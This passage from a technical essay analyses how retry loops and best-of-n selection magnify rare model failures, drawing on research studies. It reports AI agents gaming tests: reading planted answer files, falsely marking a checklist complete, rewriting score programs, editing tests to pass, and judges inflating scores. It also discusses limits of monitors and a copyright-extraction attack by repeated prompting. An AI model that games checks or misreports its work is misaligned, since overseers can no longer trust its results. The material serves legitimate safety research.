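The second column of figures is the most relevant, because developers can warn against cheating in general but can't list loopholes they don't know about. The first is harder to interpret, because a note in the directory explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them, and in one run Claude Opus 5 reported having used them. Opening the files also doesn't necessarily lead to a false pass, because a copied reference solution works. However, the monitors registered only the planted shortcuts, so agents may have used others.

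Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, where honest attempts also pass less often. Both effects raise the share of passing answers that come from cheating. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of a run, so cheating wasn't mainly a last resort.

How often current models game tests varies widely between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two older benchmarks, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* but on at most 2% of those in EvilGenie. A developer would have to measure the rate with their own tests and instructions.

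### When the software keeps the top score

With a pass-or-fail check and a single task, allowing more tries never lowers the chance of delivering a right answer. Keeping the highest-scoring of n answers can lower that chance as n grows, which is why accuracy eventually fell in the mathematics experiments of Huang and colleagues.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the shape of such curves. According to its main theorem, true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper also gives a method for finding the turning point, but the method needs a set of answers whose true quality someone has measured.

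As printed, the theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good only if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. Under best-of-n, the chance of a good answer is then 40% with one try and 61% with three. It drops to about 5% near 45 tries, then climbs towards 100%, so it changes direction twice. The result does hold for best-of-n if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who sees quality fall beyond some n can't be sure it will keep falling without knowing that the score meets this condition.

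In Iyengar's analysis, as n grows, the chance of a right answer approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest scores. That share can be much higher or much lower than the average among acceptable answers. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many judges gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when selecting by judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the same method gave only about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% when selecting by a single judge's verdict.

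A cleverer selection rule can prevent the decline but can't repair the score. Huang and colleagues proved that for any rule there are cases in which its answers fall short of the best achievable by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

Here ε² is the score's average squared error, and C is the average ratio of the ideal answer distribution's density to the model's, so the loss grows when good answers are rare.

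### A check with practically no false passes

A proof checker, by contrast, is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If it accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, apart from the remote chance of a bug in the checker. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat it as the ideal verifier. Even if a model finds a valid proof only once in a million tries, software can discard the failures and deliver a proof as trustworthy as one found on the first try.

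The selection factor is still a million, and it applies to every other trait of the proof, such as length or clumsiness. But it can't make the proof wrong, because the chance that the check accepts an invalid proof is practically zero, regardless of the number of retries.

This protection covers only the statement that the checker receives. Suppose someone wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and the model writes both the formal statement and the proof. In 2% of attempts, the statement says only that the output is in order, which would be true of a program that always returns an empty list. The model always proves this weak version, but it proves the full version in only 1% of the remaining attempts. About two thirds of the accepted proofs would then be of the wrong statement. If a person settles the statement before the retries begin, the software can accept only proofs of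 what that person wanted.

### Several steps, each with its own retries

Most agent tasks have many steps, and scaffolds often check each one. If each of ten steps has the same odds as the coding task above, the chance that all ten pass on the first try is about one in a million. With unlimited retries at each step, the job always finishes, but only 11% of finished jobs are correct at every step.

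For a rare event that could happen at any one step, retries do limited damage. Suppose the job has k steps with up to n tries each, and the event has probability at most p in every call, whatever happened earlier. The scaffold makes at most kn calls, so the event's probability is at most

knp.

With ten steps, five tries each and a one-in-a-million event, that is at most 50 in a million.

An event that needs something to go wrong at every step behaves differently, because selection compounds, as in the earlier example of the 20-step plan. With up to n tries per step, the limit on its probability rises from p^k to

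(np)^k = n^k · p^k.

Suppose one call writes a piece of code, another writes the tests for it, and a third reviews both. A dangerous bug gets through only if the code contains it, the tests don't catch it and the reviewer overlooks it. Suppose also that each step has the same odds as before, so 5% of attempts contribute to the problem and pass, 20% are sound and pass, and 75% fail. With one try per step, the bug gets through one time in 8,000. If each step retries until it passes, the bug gets through one time in 125, which is 64 times as often. A safety argument that multiplies the three small single-call probabilities would therefore understate the risk.

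The number of calls is a poor guide to how much retrying changes the mixture of good and bad results. If the steps are independent, retrying each step until it passes gives exactly the same mixture as restarting the whole job until every step passes at once. For ten steps with a 25% acceptance rate, retrying each step separately takes 40 calls on average, while restarting the whole job takes about a million attempts, which few people would pay for.

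## Retrying with the earlier failures in view

When tests reject a program, the scaffold can usually pass on an error message. In an adaptive retry, the prompt for the new attempt contains earlier attempts, scores or error messages. Developers build loops this way because feedback often helps. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to revise its programs after seeing one failed test. On a set of competition problems, 26.8% of its programs were right at first and 34.9% after three revisions.

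The np limit also fails when retries include feedback, because an adaptive retry samples from a different prompt, where p may be different. For example, a model might never approve the double dose in its first answer but always approve it after one complaint. In every test of single calls, p would be zero, so np would be zero for any number of tries, even though the second attempt is certain to approve the dose.

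### Each attempt has its own probability

The correct calculation follows the loop attempt by attempt. Let sᵢ be the probability that the loop reaches attempt i. Let pᵢ be the probability that attempt i is harmful and the chooser accepts it, given that the loop got that far. If the loop stops at the first accepted output, the probability that it delivers something harmful is exactly

s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ.

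Here s₁ is 1, and each pᵢ after the first is an average over everything that the earlier attempts and their feedback might have contained. With independent retries, every pᵢ is the same and sᵢ is (1 − a)^(i−1), which gives the earlier formula for capped retries. With adaptive retries, a test of single calls measures only p₁.

The novelist who wants to hear that her manuscript is ready shows how much this matters. When she asked afresh each time, every answer had a 15% chance of being a yes. Now she stays in one conversation and objects after every no. The table compares her original chances with two ways the AI might respond to her objections:

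| | 1st answer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | A yes within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tries | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 56% |
| The AI gives way | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 90% |
| The AI becomes firmer | 15% | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 34% |

An evaluator who looks only at first answers can't tell these three cases apart.

If the guarantee holds in every context, so that pᵢ is at most ε whatever came before, the sum is still at most nε. As with prompt search, a guarantee for the average context is much weaker. A developer can test the finished prompt that a prompt optimizer produces, but an adaptive loop creates a new context for every task, and most of those contexts don't exist until someone uses the system.

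### The checklist experiment

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, compared adaptive retries with single attempts on tasks that a model can game. In their main task, an expensive training run is already under way, and the user asks the model to check that everything on the pre-launch checklist was done. The model can look through the files with simple commands. It finds that some items, which were its own responsibility, are unfinished. Recording the checklist as complete earns a score of 1, and recording the truth earns −1. (That is the appendix's account. A caption describes success as editing the checklist itself, which would be a more elaborate deception.)

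After a low score, the software showed the model its score and asked it to reflect on how to improve. The model then tried again in the same context, which still contained its earlier attempts and reflections. The run ended when an attempt scored high enough or the attempts ran out.

GPT-4o-mini gamed the task in 2% of 512 runs, but never in 10,240 single attempts. To compare these figures, we need the number of attempts per run, which was probably up to ten. A companion experiment used 512 runs of up to ten attempts and 128 runs of up to five, and the main experiment also had 512 runs for GPT-4o-mini and 128 for GPT-4o.

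With zero cases in 10,240 attempts, we can be 95% confident that the rate per attempt is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a model given ten independent tries would game the task in at most 0.3% of runs. The observed rate was 2%, or about ten runs, which is roughly seven times higher. Even the lower end of its 95% confidence range, about 0.9%, is three times the 0.3% limit. The extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the result, and the content of the context must have raised the rate.

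The effect was much larger in other models, whose rates rose from just above zero to as much as 97%. If the ten tries were independent, each would have to succeed about 30% of the time to reach 97%, but in single attempts GPT-4o gamed the task only 0.2% of the time and o1-mini 1.1%. The percentages for the two o1 models are rough because each had only 32 runs, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. More capable models also found the trick in fewer rounds.

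These models all date from 2024. The tasks left no honest way to get a high score, so a loop that continues until the score is high could end only when the model gamed the task or ran out of attempts. The experiment measures how readily a model finds a loophole when nothing else works. The rate of gaming should be far lower on ordinary tasks, where most loops end in an honest success. The experiment also gave the model its score, its old attempts and a request to reflect all at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered most.

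Reflection didn't uncover every loophole. In the most serious task, the model could get a high score only by rewriting the program that computed it. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did so in any run.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on its own high-scoring attempts at the easier tasks, then gave it single attempts at the most serious one. When the training examples came from runs with reflection, the model rewrote its score program in two of three repetitions, though only in very rare cases. It never did so when the examples came from single attempts, but this comparison is weak because two of those three repetitions stopped early. Still, the result suggests that behaviour found through adaptive retries can later appear on a first try if developers train on the loop's results.

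### When the judge remembers the conversation

The chooser can also change during a loop. In the sum above, pᵢ is the probability that attempt i is bad and the chooser accepts it, so pᵢ rises if the chooser becomes more lenient, even if the attempts get no worse.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed this with college application essays. One copy of a language model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another copy, the author, then rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this for five rounds, starting from 23 essays written by people. Three people graded each version using the same criteria as the judge, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay.

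When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge and the humans gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge rated the rewritten ones much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The researchers showed each version to a copy of the judge that had not seen the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflated scores came from seeing the conversation rather than from using a language model as a judge.

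The researchers varied whether each copy saw one or three earlier rounds. When both copies saw the same rounds, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the humans', and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the copies saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per setting, the test could easily have missed a smaller gap. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model, given the same text, misread the criteria in the same way, so the rewriting drifts towards essays that both copies overrate. Grammar and punctuation were the only criterion on which the human scores kept rising along with the judge's.

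GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its later drafts rose. Both models are old now, but an easy precaution still follows from the experiment, which is to have the final draft scored by a judge with no memory of the conversation. This won't catch flaws that a fresh judge also overlooks.

### Repair loops with wrong or outdated feedback

Program tests apply the same standard throughout a conversation, but some are wrong from the start. Chen and colleagues took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two tests in each, so that a correct program failed both. The model had up to eight turns to revise its program, and it saw one failing test in each turn.

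All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost accuracy over the turns. Claude got worse with each turn, although it had steadily improved when the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to suit the latest message, then change it back when a correct test came up. With independent retries, a wrong test can make the software reject good programs, but the next program is as likely to be right as the first. When the models saw their earlier failures, the chance of writing a correct program fell as well.

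Few of the errors looked like cheating, so a reviewer looking for obvious tricks would miss many of them. In most of the models, the most common error was to conclude that the original reading of the problem had been mistaken and solve a different problem. This accounted for 40% to 70% of cases. Writing the wrong answer directly into the program was relatively rare. GPT-5 sorted the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

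Even correct feedback can do harm if it arrives late. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a HumanEval case in which an agent had to fix a function that shifts letters along the alphabet. The agent corrected the shift from 12 to 4, and the new version passed its check. The loop then reused an error report from the old version, and the next revision restored the shift of 12. The paper proposes tying each piece of evidence to the version of the code that produced it and rejecting it if the code has changed since.

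An agent that can edit the tests can also pass them by weakening them. Zhong and colleagues built tasks with contradictory tests and instructed models not to change the tests. Changing them anyway made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. Making the tests read-only prevents this and preserves performance on honest tasks, though agents can still write programs that recognise the tests.

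The same experiments give a much lower estimate of the effect of feedback. Allowing several submissions, with a report on the failed tests after each, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. One likely reason the effect was so small compared with the checklist experiment is that these agents could run the tests themselves before submitting. Even a single submission could therefore include many adaptive retries, and the 33% may already include much of their effect.

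Agents often write new tests as well. *ExecCritic* (2026) points out that when an agent writes both the fix and the tests in one run, the same blind spot can affect both. It proposes having a second agent write the tests without seeing the fix. The software then keeps those tests unchanged while the first agent revises its code. This resembles the separation that seemed to help in the essay experiment, but the two agents aren't fully independent, because both can misread the bug report in the same way.

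### What would a person do after nine low scores?

An imitator's tenth attempt should match what the demonstrator would do after nine low-scoring attempts. Given this, the experiments have two possible interpretations.

On the first reading, the training data cover this kind of pressure well, because people write about missed deadlines, rejected drafts and exams they cheated on. Someone who reports honestly the first time might falsely tick the box after being told nine times that the report isn't good enough. A model that does the same is imitating correctly, and its guarantee holds. The problem is that the retry loop has created a situation in which people might lie.

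Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) offers some support for this. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity for each. They then gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only for the tests, and faded once the tests passed. Artificially strengthening this pattern made cheating more common, while strengthening the "calm" pattern made it rarer. According to Anthropic, the model largely inherited these patterns from its initial training on text, most of it written by people, and later training changed when they become active.

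Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests instead that the model may be tracking the situation of an agent that is running out of options, and that the "desperate" pattern may appear only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris notes that strengthening the pattern increased cheating even when the model's text stayed composed. Both explanations trace the behaviour to associations learned from text, so the difference between them matters little for the imitation guarantee. It matters more for anyone who hopes to catch cheating by monitoring for desperation. In tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, patterns for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and patterns for negative emotions made them rarer, so a monitor for desperation could miss such actions.

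On the second reading, transcripts like these are too rare for imitation to be reliable. Hardly anyone whose drafts get rejected writes down ten attempts at one task, each followed by a numerical score and a paragraph of reflection. As with unusual prompts, a low average KL divergence over the training data is weak evidence that the model imitates people well on text this rare, so its behaviour there could be far from anything a person would do.

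Reinforcement learning makes this reading more plausible, because it trains models on long loops without human examples to copy. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the small model Qwen3 8B followed a wrong test in 229 cases before reinforcement learning and 855 after. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training reduced the number to 85. Over the eight turns, the resulting model's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5%, while that of the model trained without those examples fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. The improvement came with slightly lower accuracy on a separate set of problems. So how a model handles repeated failure depends heavily on choices made after imitation training.

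Both readings are probably partly right. People also falsely tick off checklists, so the kinds of misbehaviour that appear may well come from human text. But none of these experiments put people through the same loop, and nothing in ordinary training forces the model to misbehave at the same rate as people.

The help-seeking imitator would handle the second problem better. It treats ten attempts as one continuous run, and if its candidate models disagree about an unfamiliar transcript, it asks the pharmacist. Counting each answer as one action, its chance of approving the double dose at some point in ten exchanges is at most 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the pharmacist's chance over the same ten. This bound holds while the true model of her is among the leading candidates, and only if the patient would have pestered her for just as long. The bound doesn't protect against the pharmacist losing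 patience. If she would give in to one patient in a hundred by the tenth email, a perfect imitator would too.

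## Which human comparison is right: one answer, or the same process around a person

Suppose a politician has a ghostwriter who makes up a quotation in one of every 10,000 drafts. A model that imitates him exactly makes up quotations equally often. If she asks the model for one draft and reads it out, she runs the same risk as with the ghostwriter.

Now suppose she asks the model for 500 drafts and keeps the most stirring one. In the worst case, any draft with a made-up quotation is more stirring than every draft without one, so her speech contains a made-up quotation with probability 1 − 0.9999^500, or 4.9%. Whether the model still does only what the ghostwriter would do depends on whether we compare her speech with a single draft by the ghostwriter or with the most stirring of 500.

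The single-answer baseline compares the delivered output with one answer from the demonstrator. By this measure, the risk has grown nearly 490-fold. The same-loop baseline compares the delivered output with what the same selection process would deliver if the demonstrator answered every call. If the ghostwriter wrote 500 drafts and she kept the most stirring one, it would also contain a made-up quotation 4.9% of the time, so by this measure the risk hasn't changed.

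Both results are correct. The 490-fold increase matters to her audience because they may assume the speech is as reliable as one the ghostwriter simply wrote and handed in. The same-loop result helps show whether the model's imitation is at fault.

An exact imitator passes the same-loop test. Every step has the same probabilities for the person and the model, so the delivered outputs do too, regardless of what the chooser looks for or what feedback it gives. But no real model is exact, and selection can magnify its differences from the person.

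### When the person and the model agree in both directions

Let D(y) be the probability that the demonstrator gives output y, and I(y) the probability that the imitator does. Suppose they agree within a factor of e^ε in both directions:

e^(−ε) · D(y) ≤ I(y) ≤ e^ε · D(y) for every output y.

Adding this up over many outputs gives the same limits for any set of outputs, including all those that pass some check. So the two acceptance rates, a_D for the demonstrator and a_I for the imitator, also agree within e^ε. Retrying until an answer passes delivers y with probability D(y)/a_D in one case and I(y)/a_I in the other. The ratio is

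(I(y)/D(y)) · (a_D/a_I) ≤ e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε).

This limit doesn't depend on the number of tries. If the person and the model agree within a factor of 1.1, their delivered answers agree within a factor of 1.21, even if only one attempt in a million passes. The selection factor is about a million for both, so it nearly cancels out.

The e^(2ε) limit comes from work on differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that analyse personal data. The standard requires that changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so the results reveal little about any individual. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, proved the limit for software that repeats a private analysis until the result is good enough. They compare two datasets, not a person and a model, so applying their result to imitation is an inference. But the proof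 only requires two distributions to agree within a factor of e^ε in both directions, so the same mathematics applies.

If the software stops after n tries, the e^(2ε) limit still holds for each answer it delivers, but the chance that it delivers nothing is (1 − a)^n, which can differ by a factor of up to e^(nε). Liu and Talwar's software avoids most of this difference by also giving up at random, with a small fixed probability γ after each failure.

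### Best-of-n needs a random number of tries

Keeping the best of a fixed number of answers weakens the guarantee more. Suppose 50% of the ghostwriter's drafts are dull, compared with 55% of the model's. The politician receives a dull speech only if all n drafts are dull, so the ratio of 55% to 50% is raised to the nth power. With ten drafts, the ghostwriter's chance is 0.5^10, or 0.10%, and the model's is 0.55^10, or 0.25%, a ratio of 2.6. In general the ratio can reach e^(nε), and Liu and Talwar give an example that reaches this limit.

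They also found a simple remedy, which is to stop at random. After each draft, the process ends with probability γ and delivers the best draft so far. Let p be the probability of output y in a single call, p₀ the probability of a higher score than y's, and p₁ the probability of a score at least as high. Summing over all possible stopping points gives the probability of delivering y:

γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀) · (γ + (1 − γ)p₁)].

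Each of p, p₀ and p₁ differs between the person and the model by at most a factor of e^ε, so the whole expression differs by at most a factor of e^(3ε). The average number of tries, 1/γ, can be as large as the designer likes without raising this limit. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, lowered the limit to e^(2ε) by drawing the number of tries from the logarithmic distribution instead. The limit can't go much lower, because Liu and Talwar proved that for any reasonably useful method of choosing among many private candidates, the exponent must be nearly 2ε or more in the worst case.

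The remedy has a price, though. With ten drafts on average, the example works out as follows:

| | Ghostwriter's chance of a dull speech | Model's chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten drafts | 0.10% | 0.25% | 2.6 |
| Random stopping, ten drafts on average | 9.1% | 10.9% | 1.2 |

Random stopping brings the model closer to the person by making both worse. One process in ten ends after a single draft, and this accounts for more than half of the dull speeches. Few developers would accept more dull speeches just to bring the model closer to the person.

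Best-of-n with a fixed n reaches its worst ratios only on outputs it hardly ever delivers. Cohen and Lyu (2023), in *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations*, explain that if one ignores a failure probability of δ, the exponent is on the order of ln(1/δ) · ε rather than nε. For a δ of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is about 14, whether the software draws fifty drafts or fifty thousand. But a safety case often concerns events rarer than that, and then δ must be smaller still.

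Their technique also applies when each request depends on earlier results, as in adaptive retries. If the person's and the model's probabilities for each answer differ by at most a factor of e^ε after every possible history, their probabilities for a complete record of n attempts can still differ by a factor of e^(nε). Cohen and Lyu's limit grows mainly with the number of accepted results, as long as a rejected attempt reveals only that it failed. For small ε, each acceptance counts as about two ordinary answers. Their limit is lower only for long sequences with many acceptances, and it doesn't apply to a coding agent that reads error messages, because the messages reveal much more than that the attempt failed.

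All of these results assume that the person and the model agree within some factor on the probability of every output, which is a strong assumption for a language model. The careful pharmacist never approves the double dose, while her imitator approves it once in a million answers, so no finite ε covers the difference. Differential privacy has a looser version that allows a small extra probability δ on top of the factor e^ε. Liu and Talwar's limit for retrying then multiplies δ by a number proportional to 1/γ, where the software makes at most 1/γ tries on average. In the extreme, a patient who retries until he gets an approval always gets one from the imitator and never from the pharmacist. Retrying therefore magnifies a model's learning errors even when the baseline is a person in the same loop.

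### Why an upper limit alone is not enough

The imitation theorem is one-sided, giving only an upper limit. For a single answer that is the half that matters for safety, but retrying changes this. Suppose a check rejects useless answers but can't tell good ones from bad ones:

| | Good | Bad | Useless | Bad share of delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.2% |
| Imitator | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 9.1% |

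No kind of answer is more than twice as likely from the imitator as from the person, and bad answers are equally likely from both. Yet if each is retried until it gives a usable answer, the imitator's answers are bad 45 times as often as the person's. Retrying divides the probability of each usable answer by the chance that a single try is usable, which is 50.1% for the person and 1.1% for the imitator. The harm comes from the imitator giving fewer good answers, and a limit on how much more likely an answer can become doesn't restrict how much less likely good answers can become. As before, capping the number of tries doesn't change the bad share of delivered answers.

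For this loop, a designer needs only an upper limit on rare harmful outputs and a lower limit on ordinary competence, not a full two-sided guarantee. Suppose bad answers are at most r times as likely from the model as from the person, and the person's attempts pass s times as often as the model's. The bad share of delivered answers is then at most r · s times the person's. In the example, r is 1 and s is about 45. The lower limit is usually far easier to test, because passing an ordinary check is not a rare event.

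The help-seeking imitator does better than its one-sided theorem suggests. While the true model of the demonstrator is among its leading candidates, its own probabilities never exceed hers, and they add up to 1 − θ, where θ is the probability of asking for help. So the passing answers that she would give and it doesn't can have a total probability of at most θ. Counting the answers she gives when it asks, the acceptance rate is at least

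a − θ(1 − a),

where a is her own rate. With a of 50.1% and θ of 4%, this is 48.1%, and at most 0.22% of delivered answers are bad, compared with her 0.2%. The protection disappears on hard tasks. If she passes only 1% of the time, a θ of 4% permits an acceptance rate of almost zero. Retry loops run longest on exactly these tasks.

### The model that never saw the book

The closest worked precedent for choosing a baseline comes from copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, asked how a developer could guarantee that a model rarely reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. They compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. In the strictest version of their definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work and every event E,

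p(E | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(E | x).

The safe model takes the place of the demonstrator. It would almost never write out a long copyrighted passage by chance, so a small k makes copying by the real model very unlikely too. But if a prompt contains the passage and asks the model to print it, the safe model would also comply, so the definition permits the copy. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

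Their basic method splits the training data in two, so that each protected work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every output, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add up to one. If the lower probabilities add up to Z, scaling multiplies them by 1/Z, so k is log₂(1/Z). In one of the paper's examples, each model reproduces a different memorised work half the time, and the two models give all other outputs the same probabilities. The combined model reproduces neither work, and k is one bit. The help-seeking imitator works similarly, except that it asks a person instead of scaling up.

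Another of their methods draws outputs from an ordinary model, retrying until it gets one that is at most 2^k times as likely under that model as under each safe model. If each draw passes with probability ν, the guarantee weakens from k to k + log₂(1/ν). The added term is the logarithm of the factor 1/a from earlier sections, which the developer here includes in the guarantee.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing among n answers. If all the answers come from a safe model, any rule for choosing among them is near access-free, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as the safe model does. Vijayavallabh tested 758 passages, and the safe model's probability for a typical 50-token passage was about e^(−160). If someone made 10,000 requests, each with a choice among 64 answers, the probability that at least one response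 contained the whole passage would be below 10⁻⁶⁰.

The limit is much weaker for a passage produced in pieces over a session. Each request can multiply the probability of the session's complete record by 64, so from the 39th request on, the limit no longer rules the passage out. To exploit this, a chooser would have to help the user deliberately, for instance by picking answers that encode the text.

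In Vijayavallabh's tests with clean models, choosing among answers never reproduced a protected passage, even when the chooser favoured the answers most likely under a second model that had memorised the passages. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained the "safe" models on the passages, choosing among 64 answers increased copying by up to seven times. That is well below the limit of 64, but it shows that the guarantee depends on how safe the baseline model is.

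### How a prompt-by-prompt guarantee fails

Near access-freeness compares the two models on one prompt at a time. Aloni Cohen (not the Cohen of the imitation theorem) proved in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026) that such a guarantee can hold even while a user copies the training data word for word.

In one proof that uses many prompts, the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, which reveals nothing about any book. The real model's answer to prompt j is also a coin flip, but slightly biased towards the j-th bit of its training data. For k = 0.1, the real model gives the right bit about 53.6% of the time and remains 0.1-near access-free on every prompt. A user who asks for the same bit about 4,500 times and takes the majority answer will almost certainly get it right. Doing this for every bit reconstructs the complete dataset. The same procedure would produce only random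 noise with the safe model, so the guarantee holds for each call but fails badly under the same-loop baseline.

Aloni Cohen's other proof needs only one prompt. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas. The proof uses a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. Even if Vyas and colleagues' basic recipe is used to build a near access-free model from this method, a user who types the ideas of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, and none of its wording, still gets the full text. The recipe's guarantee allows k to vary with the prompt, and for this prompt the limit on k is so loose that it permits any output.

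Both constructions are artificial, but an attack on image generators suggests that the weakness also matters in practice. According to Aloni Cohen's account, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked a variant of Vyas and colleagues' retry method by repeating a prompt and keeping the image most similar to a protected one. With the original caption as the prompt, the attack succeeded 0.40% of the time with a single try and 13.64% with repeated tries. With prompts from an optimizer, the rates were 8.52% and 77.36%. Prompt search therefore raised the single-try rate by a factor of about 21, and repetition raised it by another factor of nine. The original proof doesn't cover the variant, so the attack is strong evidence against the approach but doesn't contradict the theorem.

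A related guarantee, *counterfactual credit attribution*, can fail even within one text. It requires, roughly, that a model credit any work that influences its output. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that a model can satisfy the strictest version of this requirement at every token and still produce a complete text that violates even a very loose version.

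### The clean room

Aloni Cohen proposes a guarantee that covers everything the user does. It is named after clean-room design, an engineering practice in which a team builds a product from a description of what it should do, without seeing the competitor's version. Even if the result resembles the original, the team can't have copied it.

In the formal version, a user starts with some background knowledge, sends the model as many prompts as she likes, and ends with a finished work. The clean room is a hypothetical world in which the same user does all this with a model trained without a particular copyrighted work or anything derived from it. The guarantee has two parameters:

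- β describes the user. She is β-blameless if, for every protected work, her chance of copying it in its clean room is at most β. This also covers works that were never in the training data.
- κ describes the protection she gets. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has a chance of at most κ of copying any protected work when she uses the real model.

The clean-room test is a same-loop baseline with a safe model in the demonstrator's place. The user follows the same procedure for prompting, retrying and editing in the real world and in the clean room, and only the model answering her changes. A user who pastes in a book and asks for a copy would also copy it in the clean room, so she isn't blameless and the guarantee doesn't cover her. The coin-flip model fails the test, as it should, because its user would learn nothing in the clean room.

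Aloni Cohen proved that differentially private training meets this standard if no more than one item in the training data derives from any given copyrighted work. If the data draw on N such works, the guarantee holds with

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The number of prompts doesn't appear here either, but for a different reason than with the e^(2ε) limit. The random noise is added during training, so the finished model depends very little on any single work. Nothing the user later does with the model, including retrying a million times, can increase that dependence.

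With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, even if δ is zero. (The paper gives 10⁻⁶, which doesn't fit its own formula.) Aloni Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, but neither Cohen nor the user can check this. The guarantee is more practical for smaller datasets. With ε = 1, N = 20,000 and a β of 10⁻⁹, the risk is about 0.005%, again ignoring δ.

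It is also hard to be sure that a clean-room model has had no exposure to a protected work's wording. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, point out that a model that has never seen a work may still have learned its wording from another work that borrowed from it. They also argue that such guarantees are too strict, because the law permits some uses of protected works. Imitators have a similar problem when their training data contain answers that users selected from an earlier model, because the "human" baseline then already includes the effects of selection.

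The comparison between whole interactions is worth borrowing for imitation, but the proof is harder to transfer. Removing one book from a large collection barely changes the data, so a training method can make the models trained with and without that book almost indistinguishable. A person and a language model differ in far more than one training example, and no known method makes them almost indistinguishable in every possible conversation.

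### Nobody asks a person ten thousand times

The most obvious objection to the same-loop baseline is that nobody would ever run the loop around a person. If each draft takes an hour, 500 drafts are about three months of full-time work, and 10,000 drafts are about five years. The ghostwriter would quit or charge a very large fee, and the politician would settle for the second or third draft.

This matters because the effort of human work limits the number of drafts, which is itself a safeguard. With three drafts from the ghostwriter, the worst-case chance of a made-up quotation is 0.03%. With 500 from the model, it is 4.9%, about 160 times as high. The same-loop baseline treats the two as equally safe because it assumes that the ghostwriter has the stamina and patience to write 500 drafts, which he doesn't. For deciding whether to replace him with the model, the fairer comparison is with the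 three drafts she would actually request from him. That number lies between the two baselines, and an organisation can estimate it from its own past practice.

A pharmacist who receives the same question by email for the fifth time knows that something is wrong. She might ask the patient why he keeps writing, or phone his doctor. Regenerating an answer removes the earlier requests from the model's input, so the imitator answers each time as if it were the first. A strict comparison that puts a person through the same process therefore needs a pharmacist who forgets each email as soon as she has answered it.

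Suppose the real pharmacist would stop answering after five emails, and repeated requests would never make her more likely to approve the dose. Her chance of giving a wrong approval is then at most five in a million. A patient who regenerates the imitator's answer 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of getting a wrong approval, which is about 2,000 times as high. The forgetful pharmacist's chance is also about 1%, so an evaluator who uses her as the baseline would find no problem. That baseline leaves out the real pharmacist's refusal to keep answering, which is what protects the patient.

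A more realistic version of the forgetful person is a large group of people who each hear the question once. Independent answers resemble theirs if the demonstrator is a large body of human behaviour. A patient could write to 10,000 pharmacists and keep the answer he likes. People do sometimes visit several doctors in search of a particular prescription, and some health systems keep shared prescription records partly to catch this, so that each doctor can see what the others have prescribed.

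In an adaptive retry, the earlier attempts stay in the prompt and the imitator can respond to them, so it makes sense to compare it with a person who remembers those attempts. Remembering doesn't necessarily make the person look better, since they may lose patience and give in, but it gives them the same information as the imitator.

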